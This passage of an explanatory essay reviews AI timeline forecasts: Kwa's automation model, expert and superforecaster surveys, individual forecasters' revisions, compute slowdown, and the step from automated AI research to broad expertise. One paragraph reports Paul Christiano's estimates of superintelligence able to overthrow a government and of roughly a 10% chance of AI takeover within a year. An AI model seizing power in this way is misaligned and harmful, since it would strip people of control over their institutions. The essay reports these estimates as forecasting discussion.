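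If AI could do a third of the tasks in January 2026, the ratio f/(1 − f) was 0.5 then. At 99% automation the ratio is 99, which is 198 times as high. If v is one third, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 198³, or about 8 million, to reach that level. Kwa assumes that algorithms were improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that steady rate, AI would reach 99% automation after 6.2 years, in early 2032.

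This simplified calculation leaves out the feedback in the first equation and the slowdown in compute that Kwa expects from 2029, which push the date in opposite directions. Kwa's full simulation also gives a median of 2032. The simplified calculation depends heavily on v, giving early 2029 at the fast end of Kwa's range and the second half of 2034 at the slow end.

Kwa deliberately made the model conservative. In it, AI never fully automates the last tasks and research taste has no separate effect, and the model doesn't use the time horizon. Kwa still thinks that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress is deliberately slowed, or growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and companies find no new method worth spending on. The forecast therefore depends on companies finding new methods, though Kwa argues that one or two more might be enough.

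In Kwa's model, the fourfold to ninefold labour uplift that Cotra inferred for Anthropic means that AI already does 75 to 89% of the work. With v still at one third and effective compute growing 13-fold a year, AI would then reach 99% automation between late 2029 and the end of 2030. Feedback would bring these dates forward, but much of the gap between them and a forecast of 2027 comes from Kwa's assumption that the last few per cent of tasks are slow to automate.

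Neither model has a track record on this question. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the simpler one and describes its inputs as educated guesses. Kwa also notes that nobody can usefully test it on data from before 2025, because AI did so little research then.

### Surveys and forecasting panels

Larger groups give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May. Its experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, gave a median date of 2047.

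The panel's target is close to TED-AI but lower in some respects. The AI must outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every professional occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel also did not assume that development would go as fast as possible, and it answered six months before METR's study. These differences explain some of the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's, but probably not two decades of it.

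The panel's short-term forecasts were too slow. It expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling every seven months as it had in the past. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The panel's median date for an 8-hour horizon was 2030. If the 80% horizon is as far below the 50% horizon as it was for GPT-5, it was already about 7 hours in November 2026.

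Yet correcting these errors might not bring the panel's date for general intelligence much closer. The superforecasters expected the 8-hour horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the experts, but still gave 2047 for general intelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later. People who expect similar scores can still disagree about how much a high score means.

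Survey forecasts also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken only a year before. That revision happened before any reasoning model existed, when chatbots were the main AI news. Different wordings of the same definition can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

### Individual forecasts

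Individual forecasters have revised their dates in both directions since 2023. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collected repeated forecasts from people who use roughly the same definition. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Nearly all who revised their forecasts during 2025 then moved them later, even though reasoning models were improving quickly. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again, as coding agents spread.

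This history suggests that reasoning models changed these dates less than agents did. Reasoning models had raised scores on mathematics and science, but agents visibly changed how programmers worked. The comparison is rough because FutureSearch grouped the forecasts into four periods, and a few people's forecasts can determine the pattern.

In November 2026, research feedback became the main subject. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimated a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Neither estimate implies that superintelligence will probably arrive in 2027.

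Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, had argued for a year and a half that models are less useful at work because they learn poorly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still doesn't think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. He appears to have changed his mind more because of AI's effect on AI research than because of its current value in offices.

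Other forecasters moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, debated Kokotajlo in late November. According to the summary in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

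If one forecaster gives a milestone about a 50% chance of arriving within two years and another gives it about 20%, their median dates can be more than a decade apart, because the second forecaster's probability may take that long to rise the remaining 30 points to 50%. Headlines that compare median dates therefore overstate how much forecasters disagree about the next two years.

The November revisions also overlap in their evidence, so they don't amount to three independent findings. Mowshowitz presents both the AI Futures Project's update and Christiano's predictions as reactions to METR's report. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Olle Häggström cites Christiano's interview as a reason for shortening his own timelines (Häggström, 2026).

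### Whether forecasters follow the news too closely

Tadepalli thinks people are revising their forecasts too quickly and that their revisions are suspiciously asymmetric. FutureSearch makes the related point that forecasters who can tell in advance that the next news will make them move their dates earlier should move them now. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance today might be at 70% or 30% next month, but they should consider the two equally likely.

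Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well. If nearly everyone has underestimated progress, one would expect many revisions in the same direction. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that many people are now making changes they should have made months ago.

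That explains why the dates moved earlier but doesn't show that they moved by the right amount. Cotra's revision in March 2026 probably went too far. Kokotajlo expected the intelligence explosion in 2028, later forecast that coding automation alone would arrive in late 2029, and now expects an SAR in 2027. Anyone who planned around his latest forecast would have changed plans twice, partly because of changes to a forecasting model.

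### A slowdown in compute

The slowdown in compute growth that Whitfill and colleagues modelled would push back the later forecast dates most. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and much more slowly after 2030. An increase in compute that takes three years at 2.6-fold annual growth takes seven years at 1.5-fold. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers.

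If an SAR arrives in 2027, it comes before most of this slowdown and could offset it with better algorithms. If it has not arrived by 2029, each remaining step takes longer. Forecasters who disagree modestly about progress in the next two years could therefore disagree by five or ten years about the final date.

### From automated research to every kind of expertise

Even a correct forecast of when an SAR will arrive doesn't establish when TED-AI will. An SAR only has to be excellent at AI research, while TED-AI also has to outperform the best lawyers, doctors, managers and scientists, whose work may depend on information that AI companies don't have. For example, a model might need records of how experts handle unusual cases, or of decisions whose results take months to appear.

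Tadepalli argues that METR's study has no bearing on this step, because it concerns only how much AI speeds up AI research. Someone who already expected progress to stall before reaching broad expertise has no reason to change their mind because of the study. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck generally plausible but has not examined it closely.

Mowshowitz gives the usual reply that a company with an SAR can use it to build better AI and so reach TED-AI quickly. The SAR might find ways for models to learn from fewer examples or to practise in simulations. Lifland expects automation to spread to chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and therefore expects the later stages to take less time than the AI Futures Model predicts.

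How much this helps depends on the share of the work that can't be sped up. Suppose the step from SAR to TED-AI would take human researchers ten years, including two spent waiting for data from outside AI. If AI does the rest 20 times as fast, the step takes 2.4 years. Making it 100 times as fast saves only another four months. But if the waiting takes only a tenth of a year out of the ten, a 20-fold speed-up finishes the step in about seven months.

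The AI Futures Model does not model data separately, but assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. It has begun to include other delays. Since August, a better algorithm has improved the simulated AI only after the company has trained a model with it, which slows the later stages. Halstead also gives a 25% chance that unknown obstacles would make the step from AC to TED-AI take at least six months.

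The evidence on hard-to-check work is more directly relevant to this dispute than any measurement of research speed. Agents have improved quickly at freelance projects that clients can judge in minutes, which suggests that much professional work does not require slowly collecting outside data. There is much less evidence on decisions whose results take a year to appear, and the 35 to 65% range for TED-AI before 2028 depends on AI mastering those decisions too, within months of an SAR.
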